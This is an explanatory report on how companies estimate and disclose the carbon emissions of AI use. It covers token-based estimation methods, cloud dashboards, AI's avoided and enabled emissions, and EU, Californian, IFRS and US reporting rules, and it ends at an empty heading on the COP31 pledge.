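Llopis-Garcia applies his method to a hypothetical European professional-services firm with 200 employees.

| Service | Data for 2025 | kg of CO2e |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, billed by the token | 90 million input and 30 million output tokens | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 18,000 messages from 50 active seats | 3.1 |
| Notion, office software with AI features | 8,000 euros | 769 (whole subscription) |

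The firm's AI total is 8.5 kg for the year, about as much as burning three litres of diesel. This excludes Notion's 769 kg, because the spend-based factor covers the entire subscription. The large gap between Notion and the other two rows may come mostly from the method, so it isn't good evidence that Notion is the firm's dirtiest AI supplier.

Llopis-Garcia doesn't know which size class the closed models belong to. Moving each one up a class raises the total to 26.1 kg, and moving each down a class lowers it to 2.5 kg. The total could also range from 1.5 to 8.8 kg depending on the region.

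The ChatGPT figure also assumes that 5 percent of messages use reasoning. That share comes from conversations with Anthropic's Claude in early 2025, before many chat products made reasoning the default. OpenAI reported that 24 percent of its Plus subscribers used reasoning models each day in August 2025. Using 24 percent as the share of messages raises the firm's total to 12.9 kg. AI emissions are still trivial for a firm like this, and a better estimate would hardly change its inventory.

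The second case is a team of fifty software developers who use coding agents. Llopis-Garcia again estimates token use from Anthropic's figures for what Claude Code costs, here 150 to 250 dollars per developer per month. At the list prices of a mid-priced model, that buys each developer about 361 million tokens a month, or 216 billion a year for the team. Most are cached input, so they amount to 12.4 billion effective tokens.

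The result is 2.1 tonnes a year with a mid-sized model and 8.3 tonnes with one of the largest. The lower figure is 42 kg per developer, a thousand times the office firm's emissions per employee. The higher figure assumes that the team would buy the same number of tokens from the more expensive model. For the same money, it would get about 60 percent as many tokens and cause about 5 tonnes of emissions.

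Both figures describe heavy users. OpenRouter, which gives access to many models, averages about one-seventeenth as many tokens per developer, though its developer count probably includes dormant accounts.

*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) logged 693 agent runs in a month and found that 99 percent of the tokens were input. The server took 94.9 percent of that input from its cache. Because of this caching, only 6 percent of all tokens needed new computation, so an energy estimate based on the raw total would be about seventeen times too high. This calculation assumes that cached tokens use no energy, while Llopis-Garcia gives them a small weight. Varying his weights for new and cached input together changes the team's figure from 2.1 tonnes to anywhere between 1.4 and 3.0.

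### Watershed's framework and Greenpixie's method

Watershed's framework offers several ways to calculate a Scope 3 figure, depending on what data the customer has. Its example is a hypothetical financial firm that buys 17.6 billion tokens a year for $100,000.

| Calculation | Tonnes of CO2e, location-based | Tonnes of CO2e, market-based |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 13.4 | – |
| Total tokens and national averages | 9.1 | – |
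| Input and output tokens, regional grid | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Google's figures for a Gemini prompt | 4.5 | 3.2 |

The default energy values in the third row derive from the same Google figure as the fourth row, so the agreement between the two rows is poor evidence that either estimate is right for this firm. Bistline, however, presents the fall from 13.4 tonnes as the estimates converging on a more accurate answer.

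Llopis-Garcia's factors for Virginia give much lower figures for the same tokens, about 0.5 tonnes with a mid-sized model and 2.0 with one of the largest. In his comparison for a mid-sized model on the world-average grid, electricity accounts for 62 percent of the gap between the two methods and training for 32 percent. For a mid-sized model, Watershed's electricity values are probably too high and Llopis-Garcia's too low, so a company that wants a range could reasonably report both figures.

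Watershed's framework reports electricity next to emissions, so a customer can see whether its figure fell because the models became more efficient or because the grid became cleaner. But it has no conversion from seats or messages to tokens, so many buyers of chat assistants would have to start with spending.

Greenpixie, another company in the field, published *Greenpixie's AI Token Methodology* in September 2026. According to Llopis-Garcia, the company measures open-weight models on Nvidia accelerators and fits a statistical model that predicts energy per token from an AI model's size and how it runs. For a closed model, it draws many possible sizes from one of five size groups, which produces a range of estimates instead of a single class average. It matches these estimates to the line items on a customer's bill and uses hourly grid data.

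This treats uncertainty about size better than a fixed class does. However, Greenpixie doesn't publish its energy values per token and scales its charts to hide the absolute numbers, so outsiders can't reproduce a customer's figure. Llopis-Garcia's factors and calculator, by contrast, are public.

All three methods come from companies or founders who would gain commercially if their method became the usual one. Llopis-Garcia founded SOMA AI, whose sustainability-reporting software uses his method, and he describes Watershed and Greenpixie as commercial competitors. Watershed consulted its customers Block and Okta on the framework and plans to add new AI data to its own platform. These commercial interests are a reason to prefer published factors, which a customer or auditor can check, over a vendor's private ones.

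### What the cloud dashboards show

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each give cloud customers a dashboard showing the customer's share of the provider's Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions. Customers can use this figure in Category 1, with the advantage that it starts from the provider's own records.

| Provider | Detail available in October 2026 | What is missing for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS Sustainability) | Separate figures for rented servers, storage and content delivery | The dashboard groups all other services as "Other", including Bedrock, which gives access to AI models |
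| Google (Carbon Footprint) | Separate figures for Vertex AI and the Gemini API, by project and region | Emissions for each model, and training |
| Microsoft (Emissions Impact Dashboard) | Figures for each subscription | Emissions for each AI service or model |
| Microsoft (Azure Carbon Optimization) | Figures for individual cloud resources | Emissions for each model |

Microsoft will retire the Emissions Impact Dashboard on 31 March 2027 and recommends Azure Carbon Optimization instead. Llopis-Garcia found no token counts, request counts or energy per answer in any of the three companies' tools. A Google customer can therefore see that its AI emissions rose, but not whether its staff sent more requests or switched to a larger model. Google also uses one general rule to divide emissions among its products, with no separate step for AI.

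A cloud provider's emissions dashboard covers only what the customer buys from that provider. A firm that pays OpenAI directly will not find its ChatGPT emissions on its Azure dashboard, even if OpenAI rents servers from Microsoft.

Combining sources can count the same emissions twice. A company that takes its total from the Amazon dashboard and adds a token-based estimate for Bedrock will count the emissions from the same servers twice. It will also double count if it calculates ChatGPT's emissions from tokens but leaves its payments to OpenAI in its spend-based total.

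### Scores per token and the ITU's method

The Green Software Foundation, an industry association, has written a standard for comparing software by its emissions. Its basic form is:

score = (emissions from electricity + a share of hardware emissions) ÷ units of work

The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* calls its result "a score rather than a total". The foundation ratified a version for AI in December 2025. According to the foundation's *How do you measure AI's carbon footprint?*, more than twenty organisations, including Google, Microsoft and IBM, took part in the workshops.

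SCI for AI has separate scores for companies that provide a model and those that use it. For users of language models, it suggests the token as the unit of work. Providers use a different unit, such as training tokens or the number of parameters, and must include failed runs and discarded versions of the model. Because the units differ, nobody can simply add the two scores.

Engineers can use a score per token to check whether a change made a system more efficient. An inventory requires total emissions for the year, which can rise even as the score falls. If a company halves its score from 0.04 to 0.02 kg per million tokens while its use grows from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens, its emissions rise from 40 to 200 kg.

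Emissions per token can also mislead a company choosing between models. Suppose one model causes 0.04 kg of emissions per million tokens and needs 1,000 tokens for a task, while another causes 0.03 kg but needs 2,000. The second causes 50 percent more emissions per task despite its lower per-token figure.

In February 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, approved a broader standard, Recommendation L.1801, for life-cycle assessments of AI systems. Llopis-Garcia considers it the nearest thing to an international standard in force, but it contains no emission factors. It also requires data on every stage from the system's inception to its use, which a developer might have but a customer with a bill for tokens does not. Watershed counts more than a dozen other groups that say they are working on standards for AI emissions, and as of August 2026 companies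 had not widely adopted any of them.

### Agreement with metered energy

Nobody has shown that any of these methods predicts the electricity a commercial AI service actually uses for a customer. Llopis-Garcia ran thousands of automated checks on his dataset and calculator, but they test whether the arithmetic is consistent and don't compare the results with metered electricity use.

Server load may be the most important unknown. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026) measured accelerators under different loads and found that they used about thirty times as much energy per output token when nearly idle as when fully loaded. The customer's bill would show the same number of tokens in both cases. To test an estimation method on a commercial service, a researcher would need token counts and power readings for the same requests, and no major provider has published both.

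## Emissions that AI use causes or avoids elsewhere

Using a model can change emissions far from the data centre that runs it. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to control its heating, and its boilers emit 100 tonnes less CO2 a year. Generating the AI's electricity emits 1 tonne a year. The hospital's Scope 1 emissions fall by 100 tonnes and its Scope 3 Category 1 emissions rise by 1 tonne. The developer's inventory also rises by 1 tonne but does not include the hospital's saving.

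The same applies when AI use raises emissions. If an oil company uses AI to find a new field, it reports the emissions from producing the oil in Scope 1 and those from burning it in Category 11. The developer again reports only the emissions from its computing, because its Category 11 covers the energy its product uses, not the fuel a customer finds with it.

### Attributing emissions and estimating consequences

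An inventory is attributional, so it shows that the hospital's emissions fell but not why. A mild winter could have produced the same result. A consequential estimate isolates the effect of an action by comparing it with a baseline:

change in emissions = emissions with the action − emissions in the baseline

The baseline is what would most likely have happened without the action, so the result is always partly a judgement.

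One method can show a fall in emissions while the other shows a rise. GHG Protocol's *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 Progress Update White Paper* (2026) gives the example of a company that replaces fossil-based products with plant-based ones. The fossil emissions in its inventory fall, but the extra demand for crops may raise emissions elsewhere by causing deforestation. Accountants call such an increase outside the inventory "leakage".

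A saving should also be additional, meaning that it would not have happened anyway. If the hospital would otherwise have bought an ordinary controller that saved 70 tonnes, the AI system saved only 30. GHG Protocol lists eight definitions of additionality from different organisations and has not chosen one yet. Some definitions depend on whether the action itself caused the saving, while others, written for carbon credits, depend on whether the project needed the income from selling credits.

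### One ride service, three baselines

Whether driverless cars avoid emissions depends on the baseline, meaning the form of travel they replace. They could use over 20 percent less fuel than conventional cars by driving more smoothly, idling less and choosing better routes, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). But they could also attract people away from public transport.

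Suppose a company's driverless petrol cars carry single passengers a total of 10 million kilometres a year. The cars emit 0.16 kg of CO2 per kilometre, so the service emits 1,600 tonnes a year. A conventional car emits 0.20 kg per kilometre, and a bus emits 0.05 kg per passenger-kilometre.

| What would have happened without the service | Baseline | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers drive conventional cars for the whole distance | 2,000 t | −400 t |
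| They drive three quarters of it and don't travel the rest | 1,500 t | +100 t |
| They drive half of it and take the bus for the rest | 1,250 t | +350 t |

The company reports 1,600 tonnes in Scope 1 in all three cases. If the passengers' only alternatives are driving and taking the bus, total emissions rise instead of falling once more than about 27 percent of the distance replaces bus travel. The increase would be larger if the buses kept running with empty seats, because they would burn almost as much fuel as before. A survey of passengers could narrow the range, but an operator that instead assumes everyone would have driven will always find a saving.

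### The IEA's estimate for 2035

The IEA estimates that AI could cut CO2 emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, about 4 percent of the energy sector's total. The estimate covers only existing applications in industry, transport and buildings, and assumes that companies adopt them widely.

| Where AI saves energy | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Energy-intensive industry | High adoption, with savings of 2–6% |
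| Light industry | Savings above 10% in highly digitalised sectors such as machinery, less in others such as mining |
| Road freight | 50–70% of fleets, depending on the country |
| Cars and buses | Mostly new vehicles, because older ones are hard to convert |
| Aviation, shipping and rail | High adoption, because these sectors already use digital systems |
| Buildings | More adoption in offices and shops than in homes |

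Data centres' electricity use caused about 180 million tonnes of CO2 emissions in 2024. The emissions that AI could avoid elsewhere are nearly five times those of data centres in the IEA's central case for 2035, and three times in its fastest-growth case. IEA analysts, writing in the Italian energy publication RiEnergia, put data centre emissions in the fastest-growth case at up to 500 million tonnes. The agency's 2026 summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, gives about 350 million tonnes for the central case, which lowers that case's ratio to four.

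These ratios compare emissions the IEA expects with savings it considers possible. The IEA warns that there is "currently no momentum" towards such wide adoption and that the savings could be marginal even in 2035. For the savings to match data centres' emissions in the central case, existing AI applications would have to reach about a third of energy-intensive industry, a quarter of high-tech industry and 15 percent of other light industry. An IEA survey found that energy companies' biggest obstacle to using more AI was a lack of digital skills.

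The two totals also cover different activities. The data-centre figure includes email, video and everything else data centres do, but leaves out backup generators and chip manufacturing. The savings come largely from systems that plan routes or control machines and heating, many of which have little to do with generative AI. A company that uses a chatbot can't offset its emissions with savings from another company's heating controls.

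### Would the savings exceed the footprint?

The IEA's analysts argue that widespread use of today's AI could cut emissions by far more than data centres add, though by much less than the world needs. This is a reasonable claim about potential, but it is misleading for a company to cite the potential cut of 1.4 billion tonnes as a forecast, or as a reason not to worry about its own electricity use. The sustainability news site illuminem warns that AI's climate promise could remain an "overhyped offset".

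One objection is that nobody has established the baselines. The IEA's estimate extrapolates from documented case studies to whole sectors, and companies that publish case studies may well be those with the best results. A single site can test its own saving, for example by running the AI controller and the old one in alternate weeks and adjusting for the weather, but such tests can't show what a whole industry would have done without AI by 2035.

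Rebound effects can also cancel part of an emissions saving, because people may do more of an activity when AI makes it cheaper. If the extra activity cancels all of the saving or more, economists call this the Jevons paradox. For example, a car that uses 20 percent less fuel per kilometre saves no fuel if its owner drives 25 percent further.

Ordinary responses to price are usually much smaller than that. The IEA cites studies in which a 10 percent fall in fuel prices raises fuel use by 1 to 3 percent. If drivers respond similarly to a 20 percent cut in fuel cost per kilometre, they drive 2 to 6 percent further, and the fuel saving shrinks from 20 percent to between 15 and 18 percent. But driverless cars also free people from the effort of driving, and responses to fuel prices don't show how much further people would travel for that reason. The IEA doesn't estimate an upper limit for rebound.

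AI could also increase energy use by speeding up economic growth. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) estimates this effect using OECD economic modelling in which AI raises global output in 2035 by 1.3 to 3.8 percent. The table gives the IEA's estimates in exajoules (1 EJ is about 278 billion kilowatt-hours).

| Energy in 2035 | EJ |
|---|---|
| Electricity used by data centres, for all purposes | 2.5 to 6 |
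| Extra demand from AI-driven economic growth | 6 to 19 |
| Potential savings from existing AI applications | About 14 |

The growth effect would raise global energy demand by 0.9 to 2.6 percent. The IEA's summary gives 1 to 4 percent, which appears to be the rounded range for economic output. The IEA does not add the three rows into a net figure because they differ in scope and certainty. The potential savings exceed the other two rows combined at the low end of the ranges, but the growth effect alone exceeds the savings at the high end. The effect on emissions would also depend on which fuels people use or save.

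Several companies may also claim the same saving, as they can with reductions along the AI supply chain. If AI helps a cement plant cut its emissions, the software vendor, the model developer and the cloud provider could each claim the reduction. These claims do little harm if the companies describe the reduction as shared, but a vendor that subtracts it from its own footprint double-counts a reduction that the plant has already reported in Scope 1.

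### AI for oil and gas producers

Oil and gas companies use AI to interpret seismic surveys, decide where to drill and forecast production. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, tested an AI agent built on a language model with 70 billion parameters. According to the IEA, the company reported that the agent made seismic processing 70 percent more accurate. The IEA estimates that widespread use of AI could cut the cost of a new deepwater project by up to 10 percent. Such a project costs about 25 dollars per barrel to develop and operate, so the saving could reach about 2.50 dollars per barrel.

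Critics call the resulting emissions "enabled emissions". Will and Holly Alpine, two former Microsoft employees who campaign on the issue, have published a peer-reviewed study of them. It suggests that AI will make fossil fuel companies productive enough to raise global emissions by nearly 5 percent, according to Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*. That increase would be about as large as the potential savings the IEA estimates and far larger than data centres' emissions.

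The IEA's own example, based on cheaper oil, gives a much smaller effect. If the price of crude fell by 10 dollars a barrel, people would burn enough extra fuel to add the emissions of 20 million cars. At 2 to 5 tonnes per car, that is 40 to 100 million tonnes a year, or 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the energy sector's emissions in 2024. The two estimates aren't directly comparable because the study covers fossil fuels in general, while the IEA's example covers only the price of oil.

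The result here also depends heavily on the baseline. Some of the oil that AI helps produce would replace oil from other producers, so counting every barrel as extra emissions would overstate the total. But some of the barrels should be counted, because more supply lowers prices and people then use more fuel.

Microsoft is the best-documented case. It offers oil and gas companies AI both to increase productivity and to reduce emissions, according to its page for the industry. In a 2021 eight-page memo to Microsoft's leadership, the Alpines objected that Exxon was using the company's technology to improve exploration and Chevron was using it for new fracking wells. Holly Alpine later resigned. In an email to executives, quoted by the climate news outlet Drilled, she wrote that the work to maximise oil production was "negating all of our good work".

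Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has defended the company's oil industry contracts, saying that working with oil companies would help them move to clean energy. He argued that the world can't stop producing oil tomorrow, so nobody would benefit if Microsoft withdrew. In *Microsoft won't save the planet*, reddmonitor answers that higher productivity inevitably raises emissions, and that oil companies reinvest the extra profit in more extraction.

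Nadella's argument is strongest if oil companies would otherwise buy similar tools from a competitor, because Microsoft's sales would then add few emissions. Likewise, if a factory could have bought an equally good system elsewhere, Microsoft can't claim much credit for the fuel its system saves. A company that assumes customers had alternatives when it assesses its oil contracts, but not when it counts its savings, will make both look better than they are.

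Some AI does cut producers' emissions. The IEA estimates that continuous leak detection at sites that companies can now inspect at most quarterly would prevent nearly 2 million tonnes of methane emissions a year, equivalent to about 60 million tonnes of CO2. It would also cost less per unit of gas saved than quarterly inspections. However, a vendor can sell leak detection without selling exploration tools, so these savings don't justify the exploration work.

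### Keeping avoided emissions out of the totals

Companies may report estimates of avoided emissions from the use of sold products separately from Scopes 1 and 3 (GHG Protocol, 2025), but GHG Protocol doesn't let them subtract these estimates from their inventories. A developer therefore can't claim a negative footprint, even if its customers avoid more emissions than it produces.

The current standards contain little guidance on how to present estimates of these emissions. GHG Protocol is developing rules through its Actions and Market Instruments workstream, which proposes dividing a company's report into four statements.

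| Proposed statement | Content | Example for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inventory | Emissions by scope, allocated by physical flows | Electricity from the local grid |
| Market-based inventory | Emissions allocated by contracts | Electricity covered by certificates |
| Impact statement | Changes in emissions relative to a baseline | Fuel that customers save or extra oil that they produce |
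| Other indicators | Measures not expressed in CO2e | Share of sales that meets set criteria |

The impact statement would have a separate category for sold products. GHG Protocol defines this category as the change in emissions across the whole system, so it could include increases as well as savings. Some critics of hourly matching prefer consequential methods for electricity, which would also fit naturally there.

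GHG Protocol has not decided whether the impact statement will be compulsory, and it does not intend the statement to cover a company's full footprint. A cloud company might therefore report the fuel saved by its building software and say nothing about its oil contracts. To prevent this, GHG Protocol could require any company that claims savings from its products to also assess the main uses that raise emissions.

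The new rules will apply to all sectors and won't include detailed methods for any of them, so somebody else would have to write standard baselines for AI. GHG Protocol will also leave it to regulators and programmes such as SBTi to decide whether impacts can count towards a company's climate target. It collected comments on the proposal from 31 March to 31 May 2026 and plans to consult on a full draft in 2027.

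## What the law requires companies to disclose

In environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting, a company publishes information on its pollution, treatment of people and management alongside its financial accounts. Greenhouse gas emissions are a central part of this reporting. For a long time, companies chose whether to publish an emissions inventory and how much of it to show. Some governments now decide which companies must report, which scopes they must cover and from what year, but mostly leave the calculation methods to the GHG Protocol.

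Many of these rules apply only to material information. Under rules written for investors, information is material if it could influence an investor's decision. The European Union also counts information as material if it concerns a company's significant effects on people or the environment. Some rules also require assurance, a check by an independent auditor. Limited assurance means the auditor found no sign of serious error, while reasonable assurance requires more testing and gives an opinion that the information is free of serious error.

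The table shows how much the rules differ for a developer that rents its computing. In the earlier example, the developer's offices cause 800 tonnes of Scope 2 emissions a year, and the electricity for its models causes 80,000 tonnes in Scope 3, Category 1. The table assumes that the developer is large enough to be covered by each rule and is based where that rule applies.

| Rule | What the developer has to disclose | Is AI visible? |
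|---|---|---|
| EU sustainability reporting | 80,800 tonnes | Partly, through a line for cloud and data-centre services |
| EU AI Act | Each model's energy use, to authorities only | Yes, but not to the public |
| EU data-centre reporting | Nothing, because the site's operator reports | No |
| California's SB 253 | 800 tonnes | No |
| IFRS S2, where a country requires it | 80,800 tonnes | No |
| US federal law | No company-wide inventory | No |
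| COP31 pledge | Nothing, unless it signs | No |

### The EU's reporting directive

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) is the EU's main ESG law. An amending law, Omnibus I, has been in force since 18 March 2026 and limits the CSRD to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than 450 million euros in net turnover. This removed about 90 percent of the companies it had covered, according to ESG Today's *European Commission Adopts Finalized Corporate Sustainability Reporting Standards*.

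A company has to report only if it exceeds both the employee and turnover thresholds. This matters for AI because a developer can earn a lot with few staff. A developer with 900 employees and 2 billion euros in turnover doesn't have to report. Separate rules apply to non-EU groups from the 2028 financial year if they earn more than 450 million euros in the EU and have a subsidiary or branch there with more than 200 million euros in turnover.

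Companies covered by the directive must disclose their Scope 1 and 2 emissions and every significant category of Scope 3 if climate change is material to them. The developer in the example would find it hard to argue that Category 1 is insignificant, since it accounts for 99 percent of the total.

The detailed rules are in the European Sustainability Reporting Standards, which the EU shortened in July 2026. The draft on which the revision was based cut compulsory data points by 61 percent, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026). Companies must use the new version, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1563, from the 2027 financial year and may use it for 2026. Reports for 2027 are due in 2028, according to the law firm Linklaters.

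The revised standards keep the breakdown of Scope 3 by category. As Llopis-Garcia points out, they also call for companies to report purchased cloud computing and data-centre services, where applicable, as a sub-category of Category 1. The 2023 standards made this sub-category optional.

How much the line reveals about AI depends on the company. A bank's figure would combine its chatbot with its payment systems, file storage and email, and a reader couldn't separate them. For a developer that rents all its computing, nearly all of the figure would come from training and running models. That figure would be the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a public AI figure, although it wouldn't separate training from inference or one model from another.

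The revised standards let companies draw their boundary by financial or operational control, and that choice can determine whether a leased data hall's electricity appears in Scope 2 or Scope 3. Companies may also omit information that would seriously harm their commercial position. A developer seems to have a weak case for omitting its emissions on the grounds that they reveal its computing costs, because competitors could learn little from an annual total that combines training and inference.

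Omnibus I also limits what large companies may demand from suppliers below the CSRD thresholds. According to ESG Today, large companies may ask these suppliers only for the information in a planned voluntary standard. The EU will base that standard on an existing one for small companies, which covers total Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions. A bank that buys from a developer with 900 employees therefore probably couldn't insist on figures for emissions per token for its CSRD report, and would have to estimate them.

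### The AI Act's energy clause

The EU's AI Act (Article 53 and Annex XI) requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. It covers energy but not emissions, so providers don't have to say which grid supplied the electricity.

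National authorities and the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for these models, can ask for this documentation, but customers cannot. Providers must give separate documentation to companies that build products on their models, but it does not have to cover energy. The Act also exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from the energy clause, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk.

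Lawyers can read the clause as covering only training, or as covering inference too. Llopis-Garcia thinks it is mainly about training and development. The clause appears in a list about the development process, straight after the computing and time used for training. A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used, which also suggests that the clause refers to work already finished.

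The wording somewhat supports the broader reading. The clause refers to the energy consumption "of the model" without limiting it to training, while another annex of the Act explicitly mentions training where it covers only training. The Commission could settle the question by using its power to specify how providers should measure energy use. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 left the clause unchanged.

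The European Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a documentation form on which companies report training energy in megawatt-hours. For inference, they report the amount of computation used in a benchmark task instead of energy. An official could use that number to compare models, but would also need to know the hardware and how busy it was to estimate electricity use.

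A developer that rents its computing has the same duty as one that owns its servers, because the Act applies to whoever provides the model. Without its cloud provider's meter readings, it can estimate training energy from the number of accelerators it rented, their power draw, how long they ran and the PUE.

Under the narrower reading, authorities would learn how much energy was used to make a model but not how much is used each day to run it. Even the broader reading would not help a company calculate its Category 1 emissions, because the company has no right to see the documentation.

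### Reporting by data-centre operators

EU rules from 2024 require operators to report on data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. About fifty servers with eight accelerators each would reach that threshold at full power. Operators submit each site's electricity and water use, renewable energy and reused waste heat to a European database every year.

These reports come from the companies that hold the meter readings, so they are a better source for electricity use than estimates based on prices or response speeds. But the Commission publishes only totals for countries and the EU, and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. The reports also don't separate AI from other computing. A developer that rents servers submits nothing, and its electricity use is included in the operator's total for the site.

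### California's SB 253

California's *Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act* (SB 253) applies to companies formed under US law that do business in the state and have total annual revenue above $1 billion. It covers private as well as listed companies, which matters for AI because several large developers have been privately held. The threshold counts all of a company's revenue, wherever it is earned, though Marketplace's *California attempts to track AI's carbon emissions* (2026) wrongly describes it as a billion dollars of business in the state.

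The test for doing business in California is much easier to meet. Farella Braun + Martel's *CARB Adopts Regulations to Implement SB 261 and SB 253* explains that a company qualifies if it is organised or has its commercial base there, or if its Californian sales exceed a limit, which was at most 735,019 dollars in 2024. A developer in New York with 2 billion dollars in revenue and 1 million in sales to Californians would have to report. A French developer would be covered only if it had an American subsidiary that met the tests itself.

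The law requires companies to follow the GHG Protocol and publish their Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and their Scope 3 emissions from 2027. It caps penalties at $500,000 a year, which is 0.05 percent of revenue for the smallest companies covered. A parent company may file one report for its whole group, so an AI developer owned by a larger technology company does not have to report its own emissions separately.

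The California Air Resources Board, which enforces the law, approved its first rules in February 2026 but later withdrew them. It then proposed moving the first deadline from 10 August to 10 November, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Companies whose financial year is the calendar year had to report their 2025 emissions. Those whose year ends in June could report emissions for the year to June 2025 or, if they had the data, the year to June 2026.

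The first reports may contain very little. Under the July text of the California Air Resources Board's *California Climate Disclosures* (2026), a company could report only what it could work out from information it already had or was collecting on 5 December 2024. A company with no such information could send a statement on its letterhead instead. A developer that had never measured its emissions could therefore meet the deadline without disclosing any. The text doesn't list assurance among the requirements for these first reports, although the statute requires limited assurance from 2026 and reasonable assurance from 2030.

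### The Ninth Circuit ruling

The US Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several Californian business groups sued to stop SB 253 and a related law, SB 261, which requires companies to report their financial risks from climate change. They argued, among other things, that the laws violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution by forcing companies to speak. On 9 November 2026, the day before the first reports were due, a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed Scope 1 and 2 reporting to go ahead. It found that the Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261 were probably unconstitutional.

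The decision depended on whether the disclosures count as commercial speech, which American courts protect less strongly than other speech. The court held that Scope 1 and 2 figures are commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations that are relevant to investment. It compared them to product warnings, since high emissions may indicate a risk of lower returns. The state therefore had to show only that the requirement directly advanced a substantial interest.

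California met that test with two of its three arguments. The court accepted the state's interest in giving investors accurate data and in cutting emissions, and it credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent under compulsory Scope 1 and 2 reporting, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The state also argued that reporting would prevent companies from misleading consumers about their environmental records, but the court found too little evidence that companies routinely did so.

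The court treated Scope 3 differently because those emissions come from "diffuse third-party conduct". It applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling interest and to draw the rule as narrowly as possible. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the requirement failed this test. Companies would have to collect data from their suppliers or use industry averages, and the court thought neither was accurate enough to justify forcing them to report when the state could encourage voluntary reports or make its own estimates. The court also considered Scope 3 emissions too remote from investors' decisions, and California had submitted no evidence that reporting them reduces emissions.

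The court's doubts about accuracy are reasonable for many customers of AI companies, because Watershed's method can give about ten times the emissions that Llopis-Garcia's does for the same purchase of tokens. The doubts apply less to a developer that rents its servers, because the cloud provider has records of the electricity used and can tell the developer its share.

The distinction between a company's own operations and those of third parties also fits such a developer badly. The developer decides when a training run starts, how many accelerators it uses and when it stops, while the cloud provider owns the machines and pays the electricity bill. Under the ruling, the developer in the example has to publish only about one percent of what a competitor with its own data centres would have to publish for the same work.

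The GHG Protocol's proposal to make Scope 3 reporting compulsory probably wouldn't get around the ruling. SB 253 already requires Scope 3 reporting, and the court objected to the state compelling the disclosure, whichever standard companies use to calculate their emissions.

The ruling is preliminary and settles only which requirements California can enforce while the case continues. The district court has yet to decide whether they are constitutional. It must also decide whether the rest of SB 253 can remain in effect without the Scope 3 requirement. If not, California could lose the Scope 1 and 2 requirements too. The statute has a severability clause, which should help the state.

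A petition for a rehearing by more of the Ninth Circuit's judges was due around 23 November, according to WilmerHale, and the Supreme Court could also take the case. *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (The Dispute Index, 2026), updated on 23 November, lists no petition in its timeline. The court estimates that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies.

### IFRS S2 and British rules

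IFRS S2 is the climate standard of the International Sustainability Standards Board, which writes rules for what companies disclose to investors. It is compulsory only in countries that adopt it, as Australia has done with its own version. Companies must report their Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions, but they can leave out Scope 3 emissions in the first year they apply the standard.

For Scope 2, companies must publish the location-based figure. They don't have to publish a market-based figure, but they must describe any contracts that readers need to know about to understand their emissions. The board decided against requiring both figures because electricity markets and certificates vary widely between countries, according to the Financial Reporting Council's *TAC Public Meeting November 2025 Paper 8* (2025), a staff paper for the committee that advises on the British version. A cloud provider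 that covers all its electricity with certificates therefore can't publish only a market-based figure of zero.

The developer in the example would have to include the 80,000 tonnes of emissions from its rented computing in Scope 3 if the information is material. It would also have to name the categories its figure covers. The standard doesn't expressly require an amount for each category and has no line for cloud services, so the developer could publish one Scope 3 total that combines emissions from its models with those from business travel and office supplies. A report under the EU's standards would give readers more information.

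The board relaxed IFRS S2 in December 2025, effective from 2027. Companies may leave emissions linked to derivatives, underwriting and insurance out of Category 15 (investments). They may also use a method other than the GHG Protocol's for any part of their business where a regulator or stock exchange requires one. These amendments mostly help banks and insurers, and don't change a developer's duty to report emissions from rented computing.

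Under older British rules, listed companies have had to report their annual emissions since October 2013, and a 2018 regulation extended energy and carbon reporting to large unlisted companies and partnerships. Government guidance encourages companies to use location-based factors and recommends that they report any market-based figure alongside the location-based one. The rules centre on the fuel and electricity a company uses itself, so a British developer that rents all its servers could report little more than the energy use and emissions of its offices.

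### US federal law

No federal rule in force requires American companies to publish an emissions inventory. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, adopted such a rule for larger listed companies in March 2024. It covered Scope 1 and 2 emissions where they were material, but the SEC had dropped an earlier plan to include Scope 3. The SEC suspended the rule a month later because of lawsuits and stopped defending it in March 2025, so it never took effect.

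Even under that rule, a developer that rents its computing would have had to disclose almost nothing about its emissions, because the 800 tonnes from its offices would hardly matter to investors and the rule did not cover the other 80,000 tonnes.

A separate federal programme has collected emissions data from individual industrial sites since 2010. It applies to many sites that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year, a threshold that a large set of gas turbines at a data centre would easily exceed. It covers emissions released on site, so it excludes those from generating the grid electricity a data centre uses. In September 2025 the EPA proposed ending the programme for most industries.

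### The COP31 pledge

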